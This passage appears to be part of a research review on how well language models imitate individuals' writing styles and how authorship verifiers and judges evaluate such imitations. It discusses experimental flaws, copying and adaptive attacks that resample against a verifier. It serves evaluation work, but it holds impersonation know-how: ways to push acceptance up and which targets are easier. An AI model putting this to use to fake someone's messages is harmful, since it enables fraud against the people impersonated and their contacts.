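GLM-4 found more of the bloggers' traits in the texts written from style profiles (0.542) than in the bloggers' own posts (0.427). Sawant attributes this to circularity. One language model writes a profile by reading the samples and listing their striking features. The judge prepares its questions in much the same way, so the profile gives the writer roughly the traits the judge will look for. The judge's questions also varied between runs. When Sawant had it extract traits three times for each of ten bloggers, the lists overlapped by only 0.22 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical.

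There is a better case for language models as judges in Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*. They gave each measure a reference text and two candidates, and asked which candidate was closer in style. The 636 test cases covered eight kinds of writing, from emails to song lyrics, in three versions:

- one candidate was by the reference author and the other came from a different kind of writing;
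- both were the same kind of writing, but only one was by the reference author;
- a model wrote both, but saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

| Measure | Different kinds of writing | Different authors | With or without a sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 | 0.815 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 | 0.733 |
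| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 | 0.722 |
| Best combination | 0.967 | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.821 |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was the best single measure in all three versions. The smallest judges were useless. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, was right in only 28% of cases, partly because it could answer "both" or "none". When the researchers forced it to choose, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

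Accuracy was lowest when a model had written both candidates, the version of the test closest to impersonation. But the text counted as correct was the one whose prompt included a writing sample, whether or not the sample had helped. If the sample sometimes made no difference to the style, no judge could do well on those pairs.

Which judge is more accurate also depends on the kind of writing. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave GPT-4o a 500-word passage and two continuations, one by the human author and one by a model. When that model was also GPT-4o, the judge picked the human continuation in 96% of the fiction cases, compared with 70% for a style embedding. On podcast transcripts, the embedding was right every time and GPT-4o only 33% of the time. This task only requires telling a human from a machine, which is easier than telling one human from another.

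A judge may also reward good writing, or a show of familiarity, whoever the target is. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge of personalisation still gave its responses an average score of 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary responses.

Their remedy is to ask the judge narrow questions, such as how persuasive a response is, and to decide at random which users want more persuasion and which want less. If the judge always gives two points too many for persuasiveness, the extra points help the model with half the users and hurt it with the other half, so they cancel out on average. A model that ignores the user then has an expected score of exactly zero. Evaluators of impersonation can get a similar effect by asking the judge to compare each imitation with the wrong people as well as the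 right one, because a judge that responds only to the quality of the prose will accept the imitation for everybody.

### Combining measures

Jangra and colleagues recommend combining several measures, because different types of measure tend to make different mistakes. Their best combination consisted of GPT-4.1, StyleDistance and two counts of shared words, with the most accurate measures given the most weight. It averaged 0.821, against 0.815 for GPT-4.1 alone, and was slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at telling authors apart. A difference of 0.006 on this many cases could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report the best of many possible combinations, which probably inflates the result.

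Combining measures helped more when no language model served as judge. The best mixture of word counts and style embeddings reached 0.780, compared with 0.733 for BLEU, its best member. This is useful for evaluators who can't send private messages to a commercial model. It is less clear that they should merge the results into one number. In Sawant's experiment, averaging LUAR and function words would have hidden that one scored the imitations far below a stranger's writing and the other scored them level with the real author's. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) uses authorship attribution, authorship verification, style matching and AI-text detection together. Reporting such results separately lets readers see where they conflict.

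### Controls

Even a good verifier can give a misleading result if the imitations differ from the known texts in content as well as style. To hold content fixed, Zeng and Nini chose one text from each dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of every target author. Any difference in score between two targets then can't come from a difference in topic. But each dataset's results depend on a single source text, which for the chats and tweets was a string of unrelated messages. Patel and colleagues instead built a test set entirely from users' posts on a forum about college football.

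The prompt must also not contain any of the text that the evaluator will use for comparison. This is easy to get wrong, because the model needs to know what to write about. Sawant first used the opening sentence of the blogger's real post as the prompt. The judge then attributed 50% of the control texts to the blogger, even though the model had no other information. When a neutral summary of the post replaced the opening sentence, the figure fell to 22%. The leak also reversed a finding. Adding five samples lowered the trait score when the prompt was the opening sentence but raised it when the prompt was a summary.

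Giving the model samples of the target author's writing causes a related problem, because the model can copy them. In Patel and colleagues' test, a program that returned one of the target's own posts got a perfect score for style. They caught this with a second score for whether the rewrite kept the meaning of the original post.

Gupta and Ishihara looked for copying directly by comparing the three-word sequences in each pair of sentences. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a model's imitation had "the developers" in place of "fitbit". The two sentences contain ten distinct sequences and share five of them, so their overlap is 0.5. Some overlap is natural, since people repeat themselves. The researchers compared two sets of reviews by each of the 100 authors and found 58 identical sentences in total. Gemini 3 Pro copied far more than that, so its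 normalised score of 30% or 41% partly reflects copying.

With famous authors, checking the output against the samples can miss copied text, because their books are probably in the training data and a model may reproduce sentences that were never in the prompt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning brings out such passages. In models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the main measure of verbatim recall was 4.6 to 4.8 times the baseline for Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* and 3.3 to 3.9 times the baseline for Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*.

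A good imitation of Ishiguro is therefore weak evidence that the model could imitate a private person from ten emails, so evaluators should report the two kinds of target separately. Models may well have also trained on the writing of private people in well-known datasets, since the Enron emails and the blogs that Sawant used have been public for about two decades. Unpublished texts, or texts written after the model's training ended, avoid this problem.

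The margin of error depends mainly on the number of people imitated. Suppose a model imitates 50 people 20 times each, and always succeeds with ten of them and never with the other 40. The success rate is 20%. If the evaluator treats the 1,000 texts as independent, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But all 20 texts for a given person have the same result, so 19 of them add no information, and the margin is actually about 11 points. Real results are rarely this extreme, but some people are easier to imitate than others. Sawant allowed for this by repeatedly sampling bloggers at random, then sampling texts from each, and recording how much the averages varied.

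### Why a verifier rejects an imitation

A verifier may reject an imitation because it doesn't resemble the target author's writing, or because it looks machine-written and so doesn't closely resemble any human's. Someone who only wants to catch a fake email can ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal when measuring what a model can do. A model that has learned someone's writing habits might fail only because of a general machine style, which a human editor or a later model could remove.

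The evidence suggests that machine style plays a part. Zeng and Nini found that LUAR and STAR rejected imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for these real texts. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the real texts. It could barely tell Enron's employees apart but was good at rejecting imitations of them. Zeng and Nini suggest that both networks may be detecting machine text without being designed to, and found that the imitations had a more varied vocabulary than human writing.

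Sawant replies to this objection that LUAR can also tell the generated texts apart by target. Two sets of texts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, and sets imitating different bloggers 0.858, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.918. So LUAR detects more than machine text, unless it is picking up the topics, which also came from each blogger's posts. But this doesn't show how much of the low similarity to real posts is due to machine style. Sawant also found a similarity of 0.753 between texts by Qwen and texts by GLM-4, about as high as between posts by a single blogger. Models from two different companies would be unlikely to write so similarly if they had mostly adopted their targets' styles.

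The comparison that separates the two explanations uses machine texts that imitate other people. The same model, with the same kind of prompt, imitates Anna's colleagues, and the verifier compares the results with Anna's known texts. These texts look just as machine-written as the imitations of Anna, so any advantage that her imitations have must come from something else. Sawant reports the necessary averages:

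| Text compared with the target's real posts | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the target | 0.756 |
| Real posts by someone else | 0.626 |
| Machine text imitating the target | 0.497 |
| Machine text imitating someone else | 0.459 |

Human texts score 0.130 higher when they are by the right person. Machine texts score 0.038 higher when they imitate the right person, which is about 29% of the human difference. The ordinary normalised score for the same imitations is −99%. Most of the gap between these two percentages arises because machine texts imitating someone else score 0.167 lower than real posts by someone else. Some of that drop may be due to format, since the bloggers wrote whatever they liked and the model wrote two or three paragraphs from a summary.

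Even 29% is probably too high as a measure of style alone. Each imitation was on a topic from the target's own blog, so it may resemble the target's posts partly in content. The average of 0.497 also includes the control texts, which scored 0.484 although the model had no samples or profile to imitate. A stricter test would have the model write on the same topics for every target, as Zeng and Nini did, and would leave the control texts out of the average.

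Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with human editors in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. They asked 81 people to edit machine-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The drafts moved more towards the editor's unassisted writing than towards other people's, which suggests that the editors did more than remove the machine style. Even so, the edited texts remained closer to machine text than to what the editors wrote without help. A verifier could reject such a text mainly for its remaining machine style, even though editing has made it more like the editor's own writing.

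With the impostors method, it is better to use human-written texts for both the target's known writing and the impostors, and to test the model's imitations of the target alongside its imitations of other people. The difference between the two acceptance rates then measures how much the model has captured of this particular person. The imitations of other people are needed for comparison because a machine imitation may match none of the human impostors well. Using them as the impostors seems to build this comparison into the verifier, but they share the machine style of the imitation being tested, so even a good imitation could match them better than it matches the target's known texts.

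## Imitation from a few writing samples in a prompt

The simplest way to imitate someone with a language model is to paste a few of their texts into the prompt and ask for another. This takes no technical skill and is probably what most people who want to fake an email would try first. In some published tests of this method, the verifier accepts almost every imitation, and in others it accepts almost none. Much of this variation comes from differences in how content is handled in each test, although the genre and the model also matter.

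### Four kinds of writing

The largest test, *Catch Me If You Can?*, covers 400 people: 150 Enron employees who wrote emails, 50 Reuters journalists, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. GPT-4.1 wrote a short summary of each of about 40,000 of their texts. The model under test received the summary and five other texts by the same person. It had to write a text with the summarized content in that person's style, about as long as the original. The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025.

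Two verifiers, fine-tuned on human texts of the same kind, then compared each imitation with the original text that had been summarized. On pairs of human texts, they were right 88% to 91% of the time. The table shows the average rate at which the two verifiers accepted the imitations.

| Model | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 97% | 60% | 18% |
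| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 96% | 66% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 96% | 56% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 96% | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 96% | 65% | 18% |
| Average of the first four, without samples | 94% | 85% | 53% | 9% |

Genre affects the results far more than the choice of model, which makes little difference except on Reddit. Blogs were the hardest genre, which fits Sawant's finding that Qwen 3's imitations of bloggers scored below a stranger's posts. The last row suggests that the models have not mastered news and email, despite their high scores there. Four of them passed 94% of the time without a single sample of the journalist's writing. They had the article's content, and the verifiers compared their version with that same article.

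Text by a different journalist would have passed far less often. Different people wrote the two texts in 60% of the human test pairs, and the verifiers misclassified 10.8% of all the news pairs. Even if every error was a false acceptance, they accepted at most 18% (10.8/60) of the pairs by different journalists. Most of the gap between 18% and 94% probably comes from shared content. Like LUAR on Reuters articles, these verifiers may identify journalists partly by their subjects.

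Attribution is a fairer measure. The researchers trained programs on each group's writing and had them name the five people most likely to have written each text. A general machine style gives the programs little help, since on average it favours no candidate. The texts written without samples show how often the programs can identify the imitated person from the topic alone. The figures for imitations are averages over the four models that wrote both with and without samples.

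| Correct author among the top five | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Imitations without samples | 86% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| Imitations with five samples | 90% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Genuine texts | 95% | 80% | 90% | 96% |

By this measure, samples helped most with emails, where five of them took the models about 60% of the way from the no-sample texts to genuine ones, compared with 29% for blogs and 15% for Reddit. Some of the gain on emails may not come from imitating style, because a sample email also shows whom the person writes to, what they are working on and perhaps how they sign off.

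The samples also made some texts look less like machine writing. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, classified 2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails as human-written when the model had no samples and 54% when it had five. For GPT-4o's emails, the figure rose from 0.1% to 17%. But GPTZero classified more than 99% of GPT-4o's news articles as machine-written, including those that the verifiers accepted.

### Emails without help from the content

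GPT-4o passed as Enron employees 96% of the time in that test. Zeng and Nini also had GPT-4o imitate Enron employees, but most of their verifiers rejected the imitations. The content gave these imitations no advantage, because each was a rewrite of the same text by somebody else. Three of the six verifiers used only masked text, and the emails in their dataset had no signatures or routine greetings.

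The tests used emails by 76 people, text messages and chats by 46, and tweets by 60. The six verifiers were a version of the impostors method, n-gram tracing, LambdaG, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem, a neural network that processes a text at the level of characters, words and sentences. Each verifier gave a calibrated log-likelihood ratio, which is negative if the evidence is against the target author having written the text.

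A large majority of scores were negative in all three genres. STAR rejected the imitations most strongly, while AdHominem's scores were close to zero and therefore nearly inconclusive.

The verifiers' confidence was highest for tweets and lowest for emails. The low confidence on emails may reflect poor verification more than good imitation, because calibration pulls scores towards zero when a verifier can't reliably tell human authors apart, and LUAR was very poor at distinguishing Enron's employees. The email scores may therefore not support the attribution results, which suggest that GPT-4o imitates emails best.

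### Copying in product reviews

Both of these tests used models that were old by 2026. In December 2025 and January 2026, Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models on the 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied least. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, totaling about 2,100 words, and a request for a new review of a kind of product that the samples didn't cover. The simple prompt contained little else, while the detailed one also listed aspects of style to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and included an instruction not to copy sentences or phrases.

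The six models wrote 2,400 reviews, using two sets of samples and two prompts per person. An imitation passed if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.2648, the threshold for the whole pool of reviewers.

| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, detailed prompt | Accepted, both prompts | Sentences copied exactly (simple / detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
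| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% | 34 / 47 |

Gemini's 32.5% pass rate compares with 100% for the reviewers' own writing, because Gupta and Ishihara chose only people whose reviews all lay within the threshold of one another. Gemini's imitations were more than twice as far from the samples as the reviewers' own reviews were from one another (0.131). Claude's were about as far from the samples as the average stranger's review (0.371), and the other four models' were even further.

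Gemini's lead also depends on copying. It repeated three or four sentences per review word for word, even when the prompt forbade it. The human baseline had 58 identical sentences in total, although it covered more text. The copied sentences include "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great".

The acceptance rate is still a meaningful measure of risk, because an impersonator can fool a verifier with copied sentences as well as with learned habits. But a sentence copied from one Amazon review can fit almost any other, while a message impersonating someone to ask their sister for money needs sentences that person never wrote. Scoring the outputs without the copied sentences would show how much of Gemini's lead comes from style.

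The ban on copying worked better on some other models. Grok's copied sentences fell from 38 to two, and its acceptance rate fell from 3% to zero. Its few successes may have depended on copying too, though the detailed prompt also changed other things.

### More samples and longer instructions

Adding writing samples beyond the first few hardly improves the imitation. *Catch Me If You Can?* varied the number from two to ten, and none of its measures changed much. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on another way of personalising models, tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. The researchers speculate that further excerpts add little information about the style and may make the prompt too long for the model to use well. If this holds generally, someone with five public emails is nearly as easy to imitate with a prompt as someone with five hundred.

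Giving a model samples on the same topic as the text it has to write can make the imitation worse. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested this with three models on a subset of its texts. With same-topic samples, the attribution programs had the right Enron employee among their top five in 36% of cases, down from 69% with random samples. For bloggers, the figure fell from 44% to 22%. The paper suggests that texts on a single topic show too little of a person's range. Random samples may also contain more incidental details, such as the names of friends and colleagues, that help to identify the person.

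The researchers also gave the model the first 50 words of the real text, or the first fifth if that was shorter. GPTZero then classified the model's continuation as human writing more often in every genre. The verifiers accepted it more often only on Reddit.

Elaborate instructions did little for GPT-4o. Zeng and Nini's simplest prompt was a single sentence asking it to rewrite a text as if the author of the samples had written it. They compared this with three others:

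- GPT-4o read the samples and wrote its own instructions, usually a checklist of habits, which it then followed.
- The prompt cast GPT-4o as a specialist in mimicry and told it to watch for features such as phrasal verbs, rare words and typing errors.
- GPT-4o drafted three plans and held five rounds of voting to choose one, then wrote five versions from that plan and voted again.

None of the three was consistently better than the single sentence. GPT-4o could list a person's habits but couldn't reproduce them well enough to pass verification. The detailed prompt in Gupta and Ishihara's test brought four of the models only slightly closer to their targets, by less than 0.02, and made no real difference to GPT 5.2.

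### Why some verifiers do better against machines than against people

Zeng and Nini compared how often each verifier rejected imitations with how often it rejected real texts by other people. They expressed the difference as a proportion:

loss = (rejection rate for people − rejection rate for imitations) / rejection rate for people

A verifier that rejects 80% of other people's texts but only 76% of imitations has lost 4/80, or 5%, of its ability to reject. LambdaG and the impostors method lost a little in all three genres, so imitations sometimes passed as the real author's writing. LUAR and STAR had negative losses in all three genres because they rejected imitations more often than other people's texts. N-gram tracing also had a negative loss on emails, where its rejection rate was 40% higher for imitations.

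The researchers attribute this at least partly to lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text. They cut all the texts to the same length and measured variety in three ways:

- The type–token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8.
- Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over its words. If p is each word's share of the text, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. Four words that each make up a quarter of a text give 2 bits. If one of them makes up half the text and the other three a sixth each, the entropy falls to about 1.79 bits.
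- Compressed size is the number of bytes left after a compression program has shortened the repetitions, so repetitive texts end up smaller.

GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the target authors' own writing on all three measures and in all three genres. Someone who writes emails all day reuses the same phrases, and n-gram tracing detects those repeated phrases. A model that keeps varying its wording will share few of them. It may share even fewer than a different author would, because people who work in the same office tend to use the same stock expressions.

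This explanation has some gaps. N-gram tracing used masked texts, in which all nouns look alike, so a wide choice of nouns can't have affected its results directly. GPT-4o must also have varied its function words or sentence patterns, and the three measures don't separate these from the rest of the vocabulary. The imitations in each genre were all rewrites of one source text, so an unusually varied source could have made them all look varied.

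Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, at its default. They didn't test whether a lower temperature would make the imitations more repetitive and therefore more convincing. *Catch Me If You Can?* used a temperature of zero, and its verifiers still rejected about four in five of the blog imitations, so lowering the temperature is unlikely to solve the problem completely.

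The product reviews give the explanation some independent support. For each reviewer, Gupta and Ishihara recorded the greatest overlap in three-word sequences between any two sentences from different texts. This maximum averaged 0.33 between the two halves of a reviewer's own reviews, but only 0.15 between the samples and GPT 5.2's imitations, even with the simple prompt, which did not forbid copying. The greater amount of human text probably accounts for some of the difference, but people do seem to repeat their pet phrases more than most of these models do when imitating them.

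Vocabulary also helps identify the ordinary writing of newer models. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), lexical diversity was the most useful feature for telling Gemini 3 Flash from human writers, and the fourth most useful for GPT-5.4 mini.

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model would be choosing between at each point in a text. Human essays averaged 29.5, while imitations by two Llama models given a couple of paragraphs averaged 15 to 16, so the imitations were much more predictable. This seems to contradict the findings above, but entropy in Zeng and Nini's sense ignores word order, while perplexity depends on it, so a text can use a wide range of words and still arrange them predictably.

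Other parts of the machine style may be very easy to remove. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to tell from word counts whether a person or one of the six models wrote a review, and if it was a model, which one. It was right 87% of the time. Among the 20 words and phrases that helped it most, "don't", "I've" and "it's" each appear twice, probably because some texts use a curly apostrophe and others a straight one.

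In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had language models guess which company's model wrote a text and explain their guesses. The explanations mentioned GPT's curly quotation marks and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight ones. If LUAR's scores also depend on such marks, a find-and-replace would bring some imitations closer to their targets. Evaluators should standardise punctuation marks before scoring, or at least check whether doing so changes the result.

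### Which people are easier to imitate

People who write consistently seem to be easier to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara measured how far apart each reviewer's six reviews were and compared this with how far the imitations were from the samples. The rank correlation was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5, and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the two GPT models. DeepSeek's correlation of 0.23 was not statistically significant.

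Part of this correlation comes from the measurement itself. If a person's samples are far apart, no text can be close to all of them, so even a perfect imitation gets a worse score. Gupta and Ishihara could check how much this matters by calculating the same correlation for reviews by other people who weren't trying to imitate anyone. Still, the correlation for Gemini is strong, considering that all 100 reviewers were unusually consistent. Acceptance rates would probably be lower for typical reviewers.

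An unusual style made no detectable difference. The correlations with distinctiveness were all between −0.16 and 0.15, and their direction varied across models. Eccentric habits may be easier to detect but harder to reproduce because they are further from the model's default style, and these effects could cancel out.

Gemini was the only model whose imitations scored better when their word choice was closer to that of the samples, as one would expect from the model that copied. So, judging by this test, a plain writer is no safer than a colourful one. Someone may be more at risk if all their reviews follow the same pattern.

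### Essays that nearly always pass

In Jemama and Kumar's own test of imitation, the models almost always succeeded. Five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families imitated the authors of 1,000 academic essays:

| What the model received | Share accepted, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the author's style | 3% to 7% |
| The author's longest paragraph | 68% to 95% |
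| The author's two longest paragraphs | 91% to 100% |
| The first half of the essay, to be continued | 97% to 100% |

Mixtral 8x7B, a model from 2023, apparently needed only two paragraphs to pass 91% of the time, while GPT 5.2 never passed a different test with three whole reviews. Mixtral is unlikely to be the better mimic, and the tests differ in several ways that could explain the results.

The most important difference is the verifier. Jemama and Kumar used the first and last 500 words of the same essay as its same-author examples, and passages from different essays as its different-author examples. A program can separate these pairs almost perfectly by checking whether the two passages share a topic, so the verifier's 97.5% accuracy doesn't show that it recognises authors.

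Its design also favours topic, because it combines character sequences with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a network that represents the general meaning of a text. Gupta and Ishihara used the same network to measure how similar two reviews were in topic.

This would explain the jump from about 5% to about 90%. When the prompt gave only statistics about the author's style, the models could write on any topic, so a verifier that responds to topic would reject nearly everything. A paragraph of the essay gave them a subject. The prompt with one paragraph did tell them to write on a different topic, which is the best argument for taking the results at face value. But Jemama and Kumar don't report whether the models followed that instruction, or whether they copied from the sample. The sample paragraphs also seem to come from the same essay that the verifier used for comparison.

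Continuing an essay is even easier, because the first half supplies the topic, the terms and the line of argument. The high acceptance rate is still relevant to someone who intercepts a half-written letter, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would write a new one.

Genre probably contributed as well, because academic essays leave little room for personal habits and language models write in that style by default. The models in *Catch Me If You Can?* likewise did better on news and emails than on blogs and Reddit posts. Scoring Jemama and Kumar's essays with LUAR or LambdaG would show how much each of these differences matters. Until then, their results are weak evidence that a few paragraphs are enough to reproduce someone's style.

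### Models from later in 2026

Stronger models came out later in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but there seems to be no published test in which they imitate people from samples and a verifier judges the results. The low acceptance rates for Claude and GPT therefore come from models that their makers have since replaced several times.

The closest experiment with a newer model used no writing samples. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the name of a forum where each was active, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then showed Opus 5.5 each comment and asked who had written it.

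They had already asked the model how familiar it was with each user, and tested whether it could name the user from real comments. The results depended almost entirely on the answers:

| Accounts | Number | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified | 31 | 5 (16%) |
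| Neither | 149 | 0 |

The model had no list of candidates, so it could hardly have named 74 users by luck. But the same model wrote and judged the comments, so they only had to match what that model associates with the user. A caricature that mentions the user's favourite programming language in every comment might make the user easier to identify than their real writing would. Desai and colleagues didn't use a verifier that had genuine comments for comparison, which would have been a stricter test.

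Even so, a model can evidently retain enough from training about some ordinary, pseudonymous people to attempt an imitation without any writing samples in the prompt. Future tests that provide samples therefore need to account for this retained information.

Evaluators can ask the model beforehand to rate how well it knows each person, then report results for the unfamiliar people separately. In Desai and colleagues' data, these ratings were a better predictor of which Reddit users Opus 5.5 could identify (AUC 0.89) than how much the users had posted over the previous year (AUC 0.78).

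## Imitation by trained models and by attackers who target the verifier

A test of prompted imitation shows what a casual impersonator could do with a model in a single attempt. If the test is fair, its result is a lower bound, because someone with more text, time or access could do better. There are three levels of effort:

- Prompted imitation uses an unmodified model that sees samples of the target author's writing in its prompt.
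- Fine-tuned imitation uses a model that someone has trained further on the target author's writing.
- An adaptive attack exploits a particular verifier, for example by discarding every imitation it rejects or by training a model to raise its score.

An adaptive attack can start from a prompted or fine-tuned model, and it can be simple. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of a model's imitations of Anna. If attempts are independent, an impersonator who can run the same verifier privately has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one accepted text in 20 attempts. In practice they aren't independent, because some people and topics are easier to imitate than others, so the true figure would be lower, though still far above 5%. Evaluators should report how many attempts the imitator had and whether it could see the verifier's scores.

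### Volunteers who imitated Cormac McCarthy

People could mislead authorship software long before language models could. *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (Brennan and Greenstadt, 2009) tested 15 volunteers who were generally unskilled in linguistics and literature. Each supplied about 5,000 words of essays, reports and other formal writing. They then read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, which has a sparse, grim style, and described their own day in the third person while imitating him. They spent only about 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

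Three attribution programs then chose an author from small groups of volunteers plus McCarthy. One program compared word lengths, letters and punctuation, another used measures such as average sentence length, and the third looked at the choice of synonyms. On the volunteers' ordinary writing, they named the right person 95%, 79% and 92% of the time. Given the imitations, they named McCarthy in 68% to 91% of cases, depending on the program, and the real writer in fewer than 5%. (*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field, says that two of the programs named McCarthy half the time, but the original paper's figures are higher.)

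These programs were fairly easy to mislead. They had to choose between McCarthy and people whose known writing consisted of school essays and work reports. A third-person account of getting out of bed looks more like a novel than a work report, whoever writes it. The experiment had no comparison group who wrote the same account in their own style, so it can't show how much of the success came from imitating McCarthy and how much from the change of genre. McCarthy's known texts also included the passage that the volunteers had just read, so any words they borrowed from it would have helped mislead the programs.

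That probably explains why 40 minutes was enough here, while the police trainees in MacLeod and Grant's study had two hours and still used "lol" when impersonating someone who never did. A program that measures sentence length doesn't detect such mistakes.

In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt repeated the experiment in 2012 with 45 people. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), another survey, reports that the programs again attributed the imitations to McCarthy, though a classifier with a much larger set of features was harder to fool than the others. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) concluded that the original study probably overstated the effect. In its tests, a program that only counted function words still identified the real writer more often than chance.

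This replication mainly tests whether the volunteers hid their identities. A text can do that without resembling McCarthy's writing, and vice versa. The 2023 survey also notes that nobody had tested such human-written imitations against a verifier.

An imitation may also show that its writer was pretending. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes an analysis that correctly identified five of six deceptive texts from the 2009 collection and 22 of 28 honest ones. Six deceptive texts are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a verifier might do better by also checking for signs of effort.

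### Five fan-fiction authors

In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rates for language models against a proper verifier. They chose the five most prolific authors in a fan-fiction collection and had models rewrite other people's stories in each author's style, keeping the content. The verifier was BigBird, a neural network trained on fan fiction. An attempt succeeded if BigBird had correctly judged two stories to be by different people, then judged them to be by the same author after the rewrite. They tested about 500 pairs of stories for each target author.

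One imitator was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The other was Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, which received the target author's stories but no further training.

| Target author | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Mistral, one story | Mistral, three stories | Mistral, all stories (4 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| B | 30% | 37% | 65% | 35% |
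| C | 52% | 52% | 79% | 75% |
| D | 11% | 11% | 46% | 48% |
| E | 77% | 78% | 59% | 42% |

The paper gives its maximum as 78%, for author E when Mistral had one story, but the same results include 79% for author C with three stories. The one-story figures also nearly repeat those for GPT-2. Three of the five are identical and a fourth differs by one point. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so one set of numbers may be in the wrong column. If so, the 78% could belong to the fine-tuned GPT-2.

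The 78% figure is for one author under one condition. The average over the five authors is 44% for GPT-2. For Mistral, it is 46% with one story, 61% with three and 51% with all of them. As with the prompted imitations of bloggers and Enron employees, more samples didn't reliably help.

Most of Zeng and Nini's verifiers rejected GPT-4o, a much stronger model than either of these. The two results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways:

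- Alperin and colleagues used one verifier, while Zeng and Nini used six, which disagreed about how strong the evidence was.
- The stories were cut to about 250 tokens, the length that earlier work had identified as the minimum for this kind of verification.
- BigBird accepted any pair that scored at least 0.29, its equal-error threshold on human texts. A text can pass such a threshold while providing only weak evidence of authorship.
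- BigBird's training data included other stories by the same authors. It may therefore have learned what distinguishes those authors from one another, which could be of little use on prose that none of them wrote.

The success rate also favours the imitator. It is calculated only over pairs that BigBird had correctly rejected, so it starts at zero and any change to a text can only raise it. A pair that scored 0.28 might pass after almost any rewrite. Rewriting the same stories in the style of the wrong author would show how many pairs pass because of rewriting alone.

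BigBird also didn't check whether the result made sense. In the original version of one published sample, a man sighs with relief about some unimportant papers. GPT-2 replaced him with a woman who had "been expecting a little more, but she'd been expecting a little more than that". Mistral's version is more coherent, but it adds "Holy crap" and switches to the first person. Anyone who knew the target author's stories would probably question whether the author wrote it.

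Neither imitator learned from BigBird's scores, so these were not fully adaptive attacks. Alperin and colleagues used small, old models and expected more fine-tuning to raise the success rate.

### Training on an author's books

Better evidence about fine-tuning comes from literary fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human writers had no time limit.

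In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as the human writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, excluding the passages that the imitators had to recreate.

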